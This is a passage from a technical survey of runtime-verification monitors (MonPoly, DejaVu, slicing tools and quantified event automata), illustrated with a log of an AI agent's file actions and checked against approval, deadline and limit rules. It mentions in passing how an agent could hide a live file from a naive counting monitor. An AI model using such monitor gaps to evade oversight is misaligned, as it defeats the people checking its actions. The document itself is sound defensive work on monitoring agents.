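For the approval rule, the monitor computes an anti-join of the current deletions with the approved files. The deletion of f1 at @3 has a match, so the anti-join removes it, but the deletion of f2 at @7 has none and remains as a violation. The row for f1 stays in the approved table after the deletion because `once approve(o)` never removes rows.

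In the live table, by contrast, the deletion at @3 removes f1 in the first of the four steps, and the deletion at @7 removes f2. The monitor then counts the rows and compares the result with 2. The report at @6 contains only the number 3, since the aggregation removes the column with the file names. An author who wants the names can extend the formula to

(c ← CNT(o) live(o)) and c > 2 and live(x),

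which returns three rows, one each for f2, f3 and f4.

The order of the steps matters if a log groups several events at one time-point. If create(f1) and delete(f1) share a time-point, the monitor removes f1 and then adds it, so f1 counts as live afterwards. This agrees with the definition of "since", but the result is wrong if the agent created the file before deleting it. Giving each event its own time-point avoids the problem, even if the events have the same time-stamp.

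### Waiting for the deadline verdict

The violations of the deadline rule are

create(o) and not eventually[0,5] delete(o).

To evaluate this formula at @0, the monitor needs all deletions up to time 5. Several time-points may share one time-stamp, so the set of deletions is guaranteed to be complete only when a time-stamp later than 5 arrives. Until then, the monitor stores the creation and the deletions.

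| Time-point | Deletions count until | Verdict arrives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| @0 create(f1) | 5 | at @6 | no violation |
| @1 create(f2) | 6 | at @7 | violation for f2 |
| @2 approve(f1) | 7 | open | no creation, so no violation possible |
| @3 delete(f1) | 8 | open | no creation, so no violation possible |
| @4 create(f3) | 9 | open | depends on f3 |
| @6 create(f4) | 11 | open | depends on f4 |
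| @7 delete(f2) | 12 | open | no creation, so no violation possible |

At @7 the monitor evaluates the formula for @1. Only f1 is deleted between times 1 and 6, so the anti-join leaves f2.

The log ends with five open verdicts, and only those on f3 and f4 can still turn out to be violations. If the next event came at @10, the monitor would settle @2, @3 and @4 together and report f3. The extra time-point that MonPoly adds by default would settle all five verdicts.

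While the agent is still running, a long gap between events delays the verdicts. If the agent had stopped acting after @6, the monitor would have received no later time-stamp to establish that f2 was overdue. A logger can prevent this by writing an empty time-point at regular intervals.

The monitor may also wait longer than logic requires. Suppose nobody may delete a file within 5 time units of its creation:

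create(o) → always[0,5] not delete(o).

The running log violates this rule at @3, when the agent deletes f1, and no later event can change that. But the monitor evaluates `create(o) and eventually[0,5] delete(o)`, so it always waits for the interval to end and reports f1 only at @6. Here the rule's author can avoid the delay by looking backwards from the deletion. The formula `delete(o) and once[0,5] create(o)` finds the same violations and reports f1 at @3.

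Combining rules can also cause unnecessary delays. An author could join the violations of the approval and deadline rules with "or", since both formulas have the single free variable o, but the monitor would then need both tables before it could report anything for a time-point. The unapproved deletion of f2 at @7 would go unreported until some time-stamp after 12. Monitoring the rules as separate formulas avoids the delay.

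If a future operator has no upper limit, the monitor may wait forever. MonPoly rejects `create(o) and not eventually delete(o)` because a deletion could always come later, so the monitor would have to keep every undeleted file on its waiting list. Past operators need no such limit because the events they refer to have already happened and the stored tables summarise them. For a finished log, the formula's author can give the future operator a limit larger than the last time-stamp. Basin and colleagues warn that the new formula is not generally equivalent to the old one, and that the output may appear only after the monitor has read the whole log.

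### How much the monitor stores

In the same 2008 work, Basin and colleagues prove that the number of rows the monitor stores is at most polynomial in the number of different values seen so far. The degree is at most the largest number of columns in any table, including the extra columns for times. The bound does not depend on the length of the trace, so a million events about the same ten files may need no more rows than a thousand.

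For `once approve(o)`, the table has at most one row per file. A table for a relation between two objects can have many more. If a thousand processes form a chain in which each starts the next, the relation desc(x, y) has 499,500 pairs.

The proof assumes a fixed limit on how many consecutive time-points can share a time-stamp. Suppose the clock in the log stays at 6 while the agent repeatedly creates and deletes f1. The monitor then has to wait for a later time-stamp to evaluate the deadline formula, and until then it must keep the tables of all these time-points, although only one name occurs in them. A clock that counts whole seconds can cause a mild form of this problem if the agent performs thousands of actions per second.

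The bound is also in rows rather than bytes, so it doesn't reflect the length of the names. It gives no fixed limit for an agent that keeps using new names, so long runs need separate measures.

Polynomial growth is still far better than an earlier bound for a related language, in which queries refer to time through ordinary variables instead of temporal operators. David Toman had shown how to discard old data for that language, which is at least as expressive as MFOTL, but the bound on storage is a tower of exponentials whose height depends on how deeply the formula nests its quantifiers.

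### From database constraints to a family of monitors

The method began with databases. A temporal integrity constraint is a condition on how a database may change, for example that nobody's salary ever goes down. In 1995 Jan Chomicki published a method that checks such constraints by keeping a few auxiliary tables and updating them with each change, instead of storing every past state of the database. The size of these tables depends on the values that have occurred, not on the number of changes.

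Basin and colleagues built on this method in 2008. Their algorithm handles formulas that nest past operators and time-limited future operators in any way. The general version stores automata instead of tables. Automata can represent some infinite sets, so this version accepts negation and quantifiers without restrictions, but according to the MonPoly paper, it is significantly slower. The next section covers binary decision diagrams, which implement the same idea efficiently.

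The first program for finite tables was written in Java, and its developers used it to test whether MFOTL could express common security policies. They then rewrote it in OCaml and called it MonPoly. In 2015 Basin and colleagues added aggregations and compared MonPoly with two database systems, PostgreSQL and STREAM, on rules against fraud. The rules were harder to write for both database systems. MonPoly was faster than PostgreSQL, which does not process a log in time order and needs the temporal conditions spelled out in each query. STREAM, which was designed for continuous data, was faster than MonPoly, but by less than a factor of ten.

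By the time of the 2023 retrospective, several monitors used finite tables.

| Monitor | Main difference from MonPoly |
|---|---|
| VeriMon | has a machine-checked proof of its algorithm, and adds recursive definitions and regular expressions over time |
| CppMon | implements VeriMon's algorithm in C++ with faster data structures |
| StaticMon | generates a separate program for each formula, and supports recursive definitions |
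| HashMon | replaces long values with short random codes to save memory |
| TimelyMon | accepts events in any order, runs in parallel, and reports violations as soon as it finds them |

Schneider and Traytel (2019) verified a simplified variant of MonPoly's algorithm in *Formalization of a Monitoring Algorithm for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, and VeriMon grew out of that work. VeriMon is often slower than MonPoly. StaticMon is faster than MonPoly, VeriMon and CppMon on many benchmarks. HashMon reduced memory use by a third on a set of product reviews, where the stored values included the full text of each review.

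TimelyMon can report violations much earlier than MonPoly or VeriMon because it does not have to finish one time-point before it reports on the next. It still needs the correct time-point and time-stamp for every event. MonPoly has all the operators needed for the approval, deadline and limit rules, but the descent rule requires VeriMon or StaticMon.

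## Monitoring with binary decision diagrams: the DejaVu method

MonPoly rejects a formula if evaluating it could produce an infinite table. DejaVu accepts negation anywhere in a formula because it stores sets of values in a form that can describe infinite sets. Its logic has only past operators, so it can give a verdict after every event without waiting for later ones.

### Files as bit patterns

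DejaVu gives each new value a number in order of appearance and writes the number in bits. With three bits, the files in the running log get these patterns:

| Value | Bits |
|---|---|
| f1 | 000 |
| f2 | 001 |
| f3 | 010 |
| f4 | 011 |
| names not seen so far | 100 to 111 |

A hash table maps each name to its number. A set of files then becomes a true-or-false function of three bits, and a binary decision diagram (BDD) represents this function as a graph. Each node tests one bit and has one arrow for 0 and one for 1. Every path ends at a leaf marked 1 for "in the set" or 0 for "not in the set". The graph leaves out tests that make no difference and merges identical parts.

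The set {f1, f3} has the patterns 000 and 010. Both start and end with 0, and the middle bit doesn't matter, so two nodes are enough:

1. Test the first bit. If it is 1, go to leaf 0. Otherwise, go to the next node.
2. Test the third bit. If it is 1, go to leaf 0. Otherwise, go to leaf 1.

The set {f2, f3}, with patterns 001 and 010, takes four nodes because the correct third bit depends on the second. The set of all four files takes only one node, which tests whether the first bit is 0. With 21 bits, one node can represent the first 1,048,576 values, while a table would need a row for each. Less regular sets take more nodes, and the hash table needs an entry for every name however regular the set is.

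For formulas with several variables, DejaVu joins the bit patterns of their values. If "input" and "read" are the first values of their variables, open(input, read) becomes 000000. To evaluate "exists x", DejaVu removes the bits of x one at a time and keeps a combination of the remaining bits if either value of the removed bit led to leaf 1.

### Negation by swapping two leaves

DejaVu negates a BDD by swapping its two leaves. If the set of approved files is {f1}, its complement contains the other seven patterns. Three of them belong to f2, f3 and f4, and the other four stand for all names that have not appeared. When a fifth file appears and gets the pattern 100, it is already in the complement, which is correct because it has not been approved.

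The BDD for `not approve(o)` is therefore no larger than the one for `approve(o)`. The rule with approve_all, which MonPoly's conditions on "or" exclude in its original form, needs no rewriting here:

for every o: delete(o) → ((once approve(o)) or once approve_all).

After an approve_all event, the BDD for the part in brackets is just the leaf 1.

At least one pattern must remain unused. Suppose DejaVu had only two bits and assigned all four patterns to f1, f2, f3 and f4. At @6 the formula `exists o: not once create(o)` should be true, since infinitely many names have never occurred. But `once create(o)` would be true for all four patterns, so its complement would be empty and the monitor would return false. DejaVu therefore reserves the pattern 11…1 for unseen values, so two bits can represent only three files.

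Havelund and colleagues also show how to add a bit during a run. Patterns with 0 as the new leading bit keep their old answers, and those with 1 get the answer that 11…1 had before. The 2020 version of DejaVu instead uses a fixed number of bits, 20 per variable by default, and reports an error if they run out.

The slower automata version of MonPoly from 2008 uses the same idea. An automaton reads a value symbol by symbol and accepts or rejects it, so it can accept infinitely many values. Swapping its accepting and rejecting states gives the complement. To represent a relation, the automaton reads several values in parallel, with a padding symbol at the end of the shorter ones. Basin and colleagues show that it can also check conditions such as x < y or y = x + 1, because it reads the values themselves instead of their order of appearance.

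### Updating "since" from one event to the next

The formula α since β holds now if β holds now, or if α holds now and α since β held at the time-point before. With "now" for the current set and "pre" for the previous one, this becomes

now(α since β) = now(β) or (now(α) and pre(α since β)).

DejaVu keeps these two BDDs for each part of the formula. When an event arrives, it moves the current BDDs to "pre" and computes new ones, starting with the innermost parts. It needs no other record of earlier events.

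In a formula α since β, DejaVu allows α to contain variables that β lacks, unlike MonPoly. It can monitor p(x) and (q(x, y) since r(y)) without translating it into the monitorable fragment, where the translated formula refers to events 13 times. The BDD for r(y) doesn't test the bits of x.

The stricter approval rule, which cancels approval when someone creates the file again, uses both "since" and negation:

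always for every o: delete(o) → ((not create(o)) since approve(o)).

On the running log, DejaVu computes the following sets.

| Event | delete(o) | not create(o) | "since" part | Implication holds for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| @0 create(f1) | none | all but 000 | none | all |
| @1 create(f2) | none | all but 001 | none | all |
| @2 approve(f1) | none | all | 000 | all |
| @3 delete(f1) | 000 | all | 000 | all |
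| @4 create(f3) | none | all but 010 | 000 | all |
| @6 create(f4) | none | all but 011 | 000 | all |
| @7 delete(f2) | 001 | all | 000 | all but 001 |

At @7 the implication fails for 001, the pattern of f2, so "for every o" is false.

DejaVu reports the number of the event that violated the rule, here 7, and the event itself, delete(f2). It doesn't accept free variables, so unlike MonPoly, it cannot list the violating values. This makes little difference for the approval rule, because the event includes the file's name. For the limit rule, DejaVu would report create(f4) but not the names of the other two live files.

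### Reusing the numbers of forgotten files

An agent that creates a thousand files an hour would use up all the numbers that the default 20 bits can encode in about six weeks. *BDDs on the Run* (Havelund and Peled, 2018) explains how DejaVu can reuse numbers whose values no longer matter. A number can be reused if every stored BDD gives the same results for it as for the reserved pattern 11…1. The monitor then cannot distinguish the old value from one it has never seen, so reusing its number cannot change a verdict.

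The rule for every o: write(o) → live(o) lets an agent write only to live files. DejaVu can monitor the running log for this rule with two bits, giving f1, f2 and f3 the patterns 00, 01 and 10. Only the reserved pattern 11 is then left when the agent creates f4 at @6. The agent deleted f1 at @3, so the stored set for live(o) is {01, 10}. Because neither 00 nor 11 is in this set, DejaVu can remove f1 from the hash table and give 00 to f4.

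If f1 later returned, it would get a new number. If it returned before DejaVu reclaimed its number, it would keep the old one.

With two variables, the comparison must hold for every value of the other variable. If B is the stored BDD for a part of the formula with the variables x and y, the free patterns for x are those that satisfy

for every y: B(x, y) ↔ B(11…1, y).

DejaVu computes this for each part of the formula that contains x and keeps the patterns that are free in all of them, except 11…1. The quantifiers add a lot of computation, so Havelund and Peled recommend running this step periodically or when few numbers are left.

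How much DejaVu can forget depends on the rule. With `delete(o) → once approve(o)`, it can never reuse the number of an approved file, because the approval also covers any later deletion under the same name. The author can instead let each approval cover only one deletion:

delete(o) → previous ((not delete(o)) since approve(o)).

DejaVu can then reuse the number soon after the file's deletion. The verdicts on the running log stay the same, but deleting a new file with the same name now requires a new approval.

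### Comparisons, counts and time limits

DejaVu numbers values by the order in which they appear, not by their size. If an auction's first bid is 650 and its second is 400, the bids get the patterns 000 and 001. The original DejaVu could therefore test whether two values were equal but had no efficient way to test which was smaller. Havelund and Peled report that the 2018 version supports numerical comparisons. The 2020 manual has an example that requires each bid on an item to exceed all earlier ones.

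The grammar in the manual still has no addition or aggregation, so a specification cannot limit a user's total withdrawals. A rule that limits the number of files has to use one more variable than the limit. At 20 bits per variable, a limit of two files takes 60 bits and a limit of 100 takes 2,020.

*First-Order Timed Runtime Verification Using BDDs* extended the method to time limits in 2020. The deadline rule looks into the future, so its author has to restate it with past operators:

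always for every o: (previous live(o)) → once[0,5] create(o).

A file that was live just before the current event must have been created within the last 5 time units. At @7 this fails for f2, which was live at @6 and is now 6 time units old. If the agent never creates a file that is already live, the two versions differ only in that the new one repeats the alarm at every event until the agent deletes the overdue file.

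A timed log must have ".timed." in its file name. DejaVu treats all events in other logs as happening at time 0, so the condition "within the last 5 time units" would hold for every earlier event.

With its recursive definitions, DejaVu can also check the descent rule.

### Speed in 2017 and later

Havelund and colleagues compared DejaVu with MonPoly on three rules:

- Access: a user may access a file only while logged in and while the file is open.
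- File: nobody may close a file that is not open in some mode, such as "read" or "write".
- Queue: each item enters and leaves at most once, and items leave in the order in which they entered.

Each trace begins with many logins, file openings or queue entries, so the monitor has to store a lot of data. The trace ends with a smaller number of events that close files or remove items. The table gives the times with 20 bits per variable, on a computer with 32 GB of memory.

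| Rule | Events | MonPoly | DejaVu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 11,006 | 1.9 s | 3.1 s |
| Access | 110,006 | 241.9 s | 6.1 s |
| Access | 1,100,006 | 58,455.8 s | 36.8 s |
| File | 11,004 | 61.1 s | 2.8 s |
| File | 110,004 | 7,348.7 s | 6.3 s |
| File | 1,100,004 | unfinished after 16 hours | 30.3 s |
| Queue | 5,051 | 158.3 s | 195.4 s |
| Queue | 10,101 | 1,140.0 s | error in the BDD library |

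On the longest access trace, DejaVu took 37 seconds and MonPoly more than 16 hours. Havelund and colleagues say DejaVu was up to 3,000 times faster, but the largest ratio among the runs that both tools finished is about 1,600. When the access trace grew tenfold, from 110,006 events to 1,100,006, MonPoly took about 240 times as long and DejaVu six times as long.

The traces probably suited DejaVu, because it gives consecutive numbers to values that appear one after another, and BDDs store consecutive numbers compactly. MonPoly did better than DejaVu on the queue rule, which relates pairs of items.

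The comparison gives no figures for memory use, but it shows the effect of using more bits per variable. With 60 bits instead of 20, the longest access trace took 88.8 seconds. DejaVu ran out of memory on the queue rule with 40 bits.

The order in which a BDD tests its bits can also greatly affect its size. Suppose x and y have 20 bits each and the formula contains x = y. If the BDD alternates between corresponding bits of x and y, it needs 60 nodes. If it tests all of x before y, it needs a separate node for each of the roughly one million possible values of x, and 3,145,725 nodes in total. In their examples, Havelund and colleagues keep the bits of each variable together. Some BDD libraries can change the order during a run. Pištek (2023) added this feature to the Sylvan library in *Dynamic variable reordering for Binary Decision Diagrams*, using a method that swaps neighbouring bits.

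The 2017 figures are of little use for choosing between current tools, because faster table-based monitors such as CppMon and StaticMon came later. In *Reelay* (2026), Ulus, one of DejaVu's original developers, compared DejaVu with his own newer monitor, Reelay, which uses the same BDD method for rules without time limits. On six such rules, with about a million events per log, DejaVu took 3.8 to 36.6 microseconds per event. Even the slowest speed, about 27,000 events per second, is far more than a single AI agent is likely to produce. Reelay was faster on all six rules, by a factor of 1.3 to 9. Ulus suggests that this may be because Reelay is written in C++ and uses a faster BDD library.

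DejaVu handled rules with time limits less well. On one rule tested with three limits, it took 13.7 microseconds per event with the smallest limit and 99.2 with the next, and it timed out with the largest. Reelay, which handles time differently, took between 5.4 and 6.5 microseconds per event.

Two studies of AI agents used DejaVu to check MonPoly's results. Kekatos and colleagues checked the 483 STAC attack chains against the same rules with DejaVu, MonPoly and VeriMon, and all three tools reported violations in the same 347 chains. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes a similar check on simulated missions. In both studies, DejaVu checked only rules without time limits, because its basic logic doesn't include them.

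## Splitting the trace by object: parametric trace slicing

MonPoly and DejaVu evaluate one formula over the whole trace. Trace slicing instead gives the events about each object to a separate copy of a propositional monitor, so an approval of f1 no longer counts as approval for deleting f2.

### Which events belong to a slice

*Semantics and Algorithms for Parametric Monitoring* (Roşu and Chen, 2012) defines slices for events that carry any number of values. A property has a fixed list of parameters, such as o for a file, or c and i for a collection and an iterator. A parameter instance assigns values to all, some or none of these parameters. For example, ⟨c1⟩ assigns a value only to c, ⟨c1, i1⟩ to both c and i, and ⟨⟩ to neither. A parametric event is an event name together with a parameter instance.

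Two instances are compatible if they agree on every parameter that has a value in both. ⟨c1⟩ and ⟨i1⟩ are compatible because they have no parameter in common, and they combine into ⟨c1, i1⟩. ⟨c1⟩ and ⟨c2⟩ are incompatible. One instance is less informative than another if the other includes all its assignments and possibly more. Every instance is therefore less informative than itself, and ⟨⟩ is less informative than all others.

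The slice of a trace for an instance θ contains the events whose instance is θ or is less informative than θ, in their original order and without their parameter values. In the running log, the slice for f1 is "create, approve, delete" and the slice for f2 is "create, delete".

The two-state monitor from the first section can check the approval rule on each slice. An approval moves it from "not approved" to "approved", and a deletion while it is in "not approved" is a violation.

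| Event | Monitor copy for f1 | Monitor copy for f2 |
|---|---|---|
| @0 create(f1) | not approved | none yet |
| @1 create(f2) | not approved | not approved |
| @2 approve(f1) | approved | not approved |
| @3 delete(f1) | approved | not approved |
| @4 create(f3) | approved | not approved |
| @6 create(f4) | approved | not approved |
| @7 delete(f2) | approved | violation |

An event without values belongs to every slice. For instance, approve_all moves every monitor copy to "approved". The monitor keeps a copy for the empty binding ⟨⟩ as well. A file that first appears later starts from that copy's state, so it also counts as approved.

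The slice for θ excludes events that are more informative than θ. For example, the slice for ⟨c1⟩ contains updates to the collection c1 but not the creation of an iterator over it, because including iterator events would mix those of different iterators.

The monitor for a single slice can use any formalism. One of Roşu and Chen's examples requires every function to release each lock as many times as it acquires it. Expressing this property requires a context-free grammar, whose monitor needs a stack. Another example calculates the success rate of each action with two counters per action. The spacecraft radio property from the DejaVu manual, which needed a recursive rule in past-time LTL, needs only a two-state automaton per channel.

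In exchange, all parameters must come at the front of the property. Roşu and Chen do not allow new parameters inside the formula, because they make no assumptions about the formula's language.

### A collection and its iterator

In Java, an iterator is an object that steps through the elements of a collection. A program should not keep using an iterator after changing its collection. The relevant events are create(c, i), which creates iterator i for collection c; update(c), which changes c; and next(i), which moves i to the next element.

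Roşu and Chen describe violations by the regular expression "create next\* update+ next", where \* means any number of times and + means at least once. Read literally, this misses violations on any collection that the program changed before it created the iterator, because those updates are also in the slice. The following version allows for them:

update\* create next\* update+ next

Its automaton starts in the state "idle". Creating the iterator moves the automaton to "in use", a later update moves it to "changed", and using the iterator after that moves it to "violation". If an event does not fit the pattern, the automaton moves to "ruled out", because the slice can then never match.

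When an event with instance θ arrives, the monitor

1. combines θ with every stored instance that is compatible with it
2. creates a monitor copy for each combination that doesn't have one yet
3. sends the event to the copies for all these combinations.

A new copy inherits the state of the most informative stored instance that is less informative than the new one. The table shows all copies after each event of a short trace.

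| Event | ⟨⟩ | ⟨c1⟩ | ⟨i1⟩ | ⟨c1, i1⟩ | ⟨c2⟩ | ⟨c2, i1⟩ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | idle | | | | | |
| update(c1) | idle | idle | | | | |
| create(c1, i1) | idle | idle | | in use | | |
| next(i1) | idle | idle | ruled out | in use | | |
| update(c2) | idle | idle | ruled out | in use | idle | ruled out |
| update(c1) | idle | idle | ruled out | changed | idle | ruled out |
| next(i1) | idle | idle | ruled out | violation | idle | ruled out |

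At the fourth event, the monitor combines ⟨c2⟩ with the stored instance ⟨i1⟩. The slice for ⟨c2, i1⟩ already contains next(i1), so the new copy has to start from the state of ⟨i1⟩, which is "ruled out". Starting from the state of ⟨⟩, which is "idle", would ignore next(i1).

A new instance always has exactly one most informative predecessor, because any two stored instances that are less informative than it are compatible, and the monitor has already stored their combination. The new copy therefore has the correct state without the monitor rereading the trace.

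Early versions of JavaMOP, a slicing tool for Java programs, could not monitor this pattern because they required the first event of every slice to give values to all parameters. Here the first event can be update(c1), which gives no value for the iterator. Roşu and Chen's algorithm removed this restriction.

### Useless combinations

The copy for ⟨c2, i1⟩ can never report anything because i1 is an iterator over c1. Such copies soon become the majority. If a program updates 1,000 collections and steps through each with its own iterator, the monitor creates 1,000,000 copies for pairs, 2,000 for single objects and one for ⟨⟩. Only 1,000 of those pairs contain an iterator and the collection it iterates over.

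JavaMOP uses enable sets, which it computes from the pattern before the run, to avoid useless copies. An event's enable set lists which parameters can already have values when the event occurs in a slice that may still end in a violation.

| Event | Parameters that earlier events may have fixed |
|---|---|
| update(c) | none; c; c and i |
| create(c, i) | none; c |
| next(i) | c and i |

Therefore, next(i1) can contribute to a violation only if the slice already has a collection and an iterator. The monitor updates ⟨c1, i1⟩ but does not create ⟨i1⟩, so there is no iterator to combine with c2 when update(c2) occurs. The short trace then needs four copies instead of six, and the program with a thousand collections needs 2,001 instead of 1,002,001.

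The monitor must still record that it skipped next(i1). If create(c1, i1) came later, the slice for that pair would begin with the skipped event and could not match the pattern. This order is impossible in a Java program, but it can occur in a log that combines records from several machines.

MarQ, a slicing tool by Reger, Cuenca Cruz and Rydeheard (*MARQ*), generalises enable sets by using the automaton to determine whether a new copy could make any observable difference. By this criterion, even ⟨c1⟩ and ⟨c2⟩ are unnecessary in the example, because an update leaves them in the same state as ⟨⟩.

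The monitor also has to find the right copies quickly. Roşu and Chen's faster algorithm keeps an index from each instance to the stored instances that are more informative. When update(c1) arrives, the monitor finds ⟨c1, i1⟩ in the index without searching through all copies. Reger and colleagues tested a simple version of their monitor on a trace of a million events about 5,000 resources, and it took 96 seconds. Looking up each resource directly reduced this to 0.2 seconds, and removing support for features the rule did not use saved another 0.1 seconds.

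### Discarding copies of dead objects

Even without useless combinations, a monitor may need very many copies. Jin, Meredith and colleagues note in *JavaMOP* that a single run of a Java program often creates hundreds of thousands of iterators. Roşu and Chen mention tables with billions of entries.

Java's garbage collector makes it possible to discard many of these copies. It removes objects that the program can no longer reach, so no later event can involve them. The monitor can therefore discard any copy that would need another event about a removed object to report a violation.

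In the iterator example, every violation ends with next(i1), so once i1 is gone, the monitor can discard the copy for ⟨c1, i1⟩, even if c1 is still in use. If c1 is gone first and the copy is in the state "changed", the monitor has to keep the copy, because next(i1) alone would complete the pattern. A tool that waits until both objects are gone would keep a copy for every iterator over a collection that lasts the whole run.

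Tracematches, an earlier tool that searches for regular patterns in Java executions, removed data about dead objects. This prevents memory leaks, because the garbage collector cannot remove an iterator while a monitor keeps a normal reference to it. JavaMOP and its commercial successor RV discard copies lazily. They remove outdated entries when they come across them while handling other events, instead of searching all their tables whenever an object dies. This saves time, but some copies stay in memory longer than necessary.

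Garbage collection can also reveal that a program has broken a rule when no event could show this. For example, suppose a program must close every file it opens. If the collector removes the object for an open file, the program can no longer close that file, so the monitor can report a violation before the run ends. *A Story of Parametric Trace Slicing, Garbage and Static Analysis* (Reger, 2017) proposes improving both uses by analysing the program in advance to find where objects become unreachable.

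### Files and accounts

A monitor gets no signal from a garbage collector when an agent will never use a file or cloud account again, and the same is true for objects in any recorded log. Kassem, Falcone and Lafourcade, for instance, used MarQ to check logs of electronic exams for irregularities. MarQ does not collect garbage by default, which suits recorded logs.

One replacement is an event that marks the end of an object. If the system never reuses identifiers, the monitor can discard the copy for f1 after delete(f1). Otherwise, it must keep the copy, just as DejaVu must keep the number of an approved file.

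The monitor can also discard a copy that is in the same state as its most informative predecessor. If another event about the object arrives, the new copy will inherit the correct state. The monitor doesn't need to know whether the object still exists. In the running log, f2, f3 and f4 are in the state "not approved" just before the last event, as is ⟨⟩, so only f1 needs a copy. MonPoly's table of approved files also has only one row, f1. If each approval covers only one deletion, f1 returns to "not approved" at @3 and no longer needs a copy either.

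Whoever writes a rule about accounts must choose carefully which event counts as final. Suppose the rule forbids using an account after it is revoked, and the monitor discards the account's copy when someone closes the account. If the provider later restores the account without lifting the revocation, the monitor starts a new copy with no record of the revocation and misses any later use that breaks the rule. Objects can also disappear without an event, as when a file expires. A regular inventory of existing objects would let the monitor remove the copies for objects that are gone.

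### Measurements from 2012 to 2015

Monitoring with JavaMOP increased running time by 15% on average on DaCapo, a collection of Java benchmark programs, according to Jin and colleagues.

In 2014, several tools took part in the first international runtime verification competition. MarQ won the track for recorded logs with 339 points, ahead of MonPoly with 294. Reger and colleagues report these times for four of the rules:

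| Rule | Events | MonPoly | MarQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No user withdraws more than $10,000 in 28 days | 315,000 | 1.5 s | 2.6 s |
| Processes run in the right groups and phases | 823,000 | 2.0 s | 0.6 s |
| The data chunks on a connection eventually become small enough | 1,400,000 | 8.4 s | 3.6 s |
| Each resource goes through its life cycle in the right order | 10,000,000 | 3,405 s | 2.0 s |

MonPoly was faster on the withdrawal rule, which its own developers had supplied, but it took almost an hour on the resource rule, which MarQ checked in two seconds. Reger and colleagues attribute this to the part of the resource rule that requires something to happen eventually, which MonPoly can check only with a very large time limit. The result is therefore little evidence of how MonPoly performs on rules that refer only to the past, such as the approval rule.

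In the track for running Java programs, MarQ scored 396.51 points and JavaMOP 396.45. JavaMOP was slightly faster and MarQ used slightly less memory. Reger and colleagues consider the two equally good on these benchmarks.

The catalogue entry *QEA* (gitmoss.fyi, 2025) lists MarQ's code as unmaintained and last updated in 2019. However, for a rule with one parameter, a programmer can implement slicing without a special tool, using a function that computes the next state and a hash table that stores a state for each identifier.

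### What separate slices cannot express

Suppose an agent must have at least one live backup at every moment after the first event. Consider these two traces:

- create(b1), create(b2), delete(b1)
- create(b1), delete(b1), create(b2)

The first trace obeys the rule, but the second breaks it after the deletion, when no backup is left. In both traces, the slice for b1 is "create, delete" and the slice for b2 is "create", so no monitor that reads these slices separately can distinguish the traces.

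The limit rule has a similar problem. Written with quantifiers, it needs three variables a, b and c for three live files, and create(f1) must be able to give a value to any of them. Barringer, Falcone and colleagues explain in *Quantified Event Automata* that each event name in Roşu and Chen's approach has only one list of parameters, so create(o) can give a value to o but not to a, b or c. Their example is a rule that two philosophers may never speak at the same time, which is the limit rule with a limit of one.

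The author could remove the file names and count events instead. An automaton with the states "none live", "one live", "two live" and "violation" then reads the whole log as a single slice and correctly reports a violation at @6. However, it counts a second deletion of f1 as the deletion of another file, so the agent could hide a third live file by deleting f1 twice.

Adding an approver to the approval rule causes another problem. Suppose approve(p, o) means that person p approved file o, and both p and o are parameters. On the trace approve(alice, f1), delete(f1), the slice for Bob and f1 contains only the deletion, so the monitor reports a violation even though Alice approved the file. The property requires everyone's approval, as does the formula about published reports when its quantifier is in the wrong place. Removing the approver's name from the event avoids this, but it doesn't work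 if the same person must review the file and then approve it, because a review by Alice and an approval by Bob would then pass.

### Quantified event automata

Barringer and colleagues designed quantified event automata to remove these restrictions, and MarQ implements them. They extend slicing in three ways:

- The same event name can appear with different variables.
- Variables can be quantified with "exists" as well as "for every", in any order.
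- Variables without a quantifier are free, which means that the automaton can store a new value in them during the run and compare it with others.

Free variables are useful when a value changes. In an auction, for example, each bid on an item must exceed the previous one. The specification quantifies over the item, so that each item has its own automaton, and leaves the bid amount free. Each automaton stores the highest bid so far and compares new bids with it.

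The limit rule needs no quantified variable. For a limit of two, an automaton can store the names of the live files in two free variables, x and y. A deletion empties a variable only if the name matches, so a second deletion of f1 no longer hides another file. Creating a third file while both variables are full is a violation. A limit of 100 needs 100 free variables. With quantifiers, even a limit of two would need three variables, which gives 200³ = 8 million combinations of values for 200 files.

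Barringer and colleagues illustrate mixed quantifiers with an election in which every voter must belong to some party and have ranked all of its candidates. In their trace, Tom belongs to the red party and Ali to the blue one. The red party has two candidates and the blue party one, so there are 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations of voter, party and candidate. Ali has ranked the only blue candidate, but Tom has ranked just one of the red ones, so the trace will not satisfy the rule until he ranks the other. A new red candidate could change the verdict again, so the monitor gives only provisional verdicts on rules that mix "for every" and "exists".

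The review rule has the same form. With the quantifiers "for every o, exists p", the automaton accepts a deletion only if the same person reviewed and approved the file.

MarQ can monitor the descent rule with a nondeterministic automaton that, for each process x, stores one descendant in a free variable z. When that descendant spawns a process, the automaton branches, keeping z unchanged in one branch and setting it to the new process in the other. It detects a violation if the stored process acts after x has been revoked. On the trace with four processes, it follows the chain from p1 to p4 and detects act(p4). It needs one entry for each pair of ancestor and descendant, so it stores about as much as the recursive relation desc(x, y).

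Quantified variables slow monitoring in all slicing tools, because n variables with d possible values each can produce dⁿ combinations. Reger and colleagues therefore recommend replacing quantified variables with free ones where possible. One of their rules says that an object's hash code, a number computed from its contents, must not change while the object is in any collection that uses hashing. They first wrote the rule by quantifying over both objects and collections. Rewriting it to use a counter for the number of collections that contain the object reduced the time for four million events from 12.3 to 0.9 seconds.

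### Slicing compared with first-order temporal logic

In *From First-order Temporal Logic to Parametric Trace Slicing*, Reger and Rydeheard (2015) identify fragments of first-order temporal logic that slicing can handle and translate formulas from these fragments into automata.

The approval rule is easy to translate because events about other files have no effect on whether the deletion of f1 is allowed. "Previous" behaves differently. Consider the formula

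for every o: delete(o) → previous approve(o)

on the run approve(f1), approve(f2), delete(f1), delete(f2). In first-order temporal logic, it fails at both deletions, because the event just before delete(f1) is approve(f2) and the event just before delete(f2) is delete(f1). In the slice for each file, however, the approval comes immediately before the deletion, so a slicing monitor accepts both. "Previous" now means "the previous event about this object". This is often what the author wants, but an author who moves a rule from one tool to another has to check it.

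Plain slicing cannot express the backup rule, but first-order temporal logic can, by requiring `exists o: live(o)` at every time-point. Slicing with a grammar can check that each function releases a lock as often as it acquires it. Ordinary first-order temporal logic cannot express this rule because it has no operator for matching nested calls.

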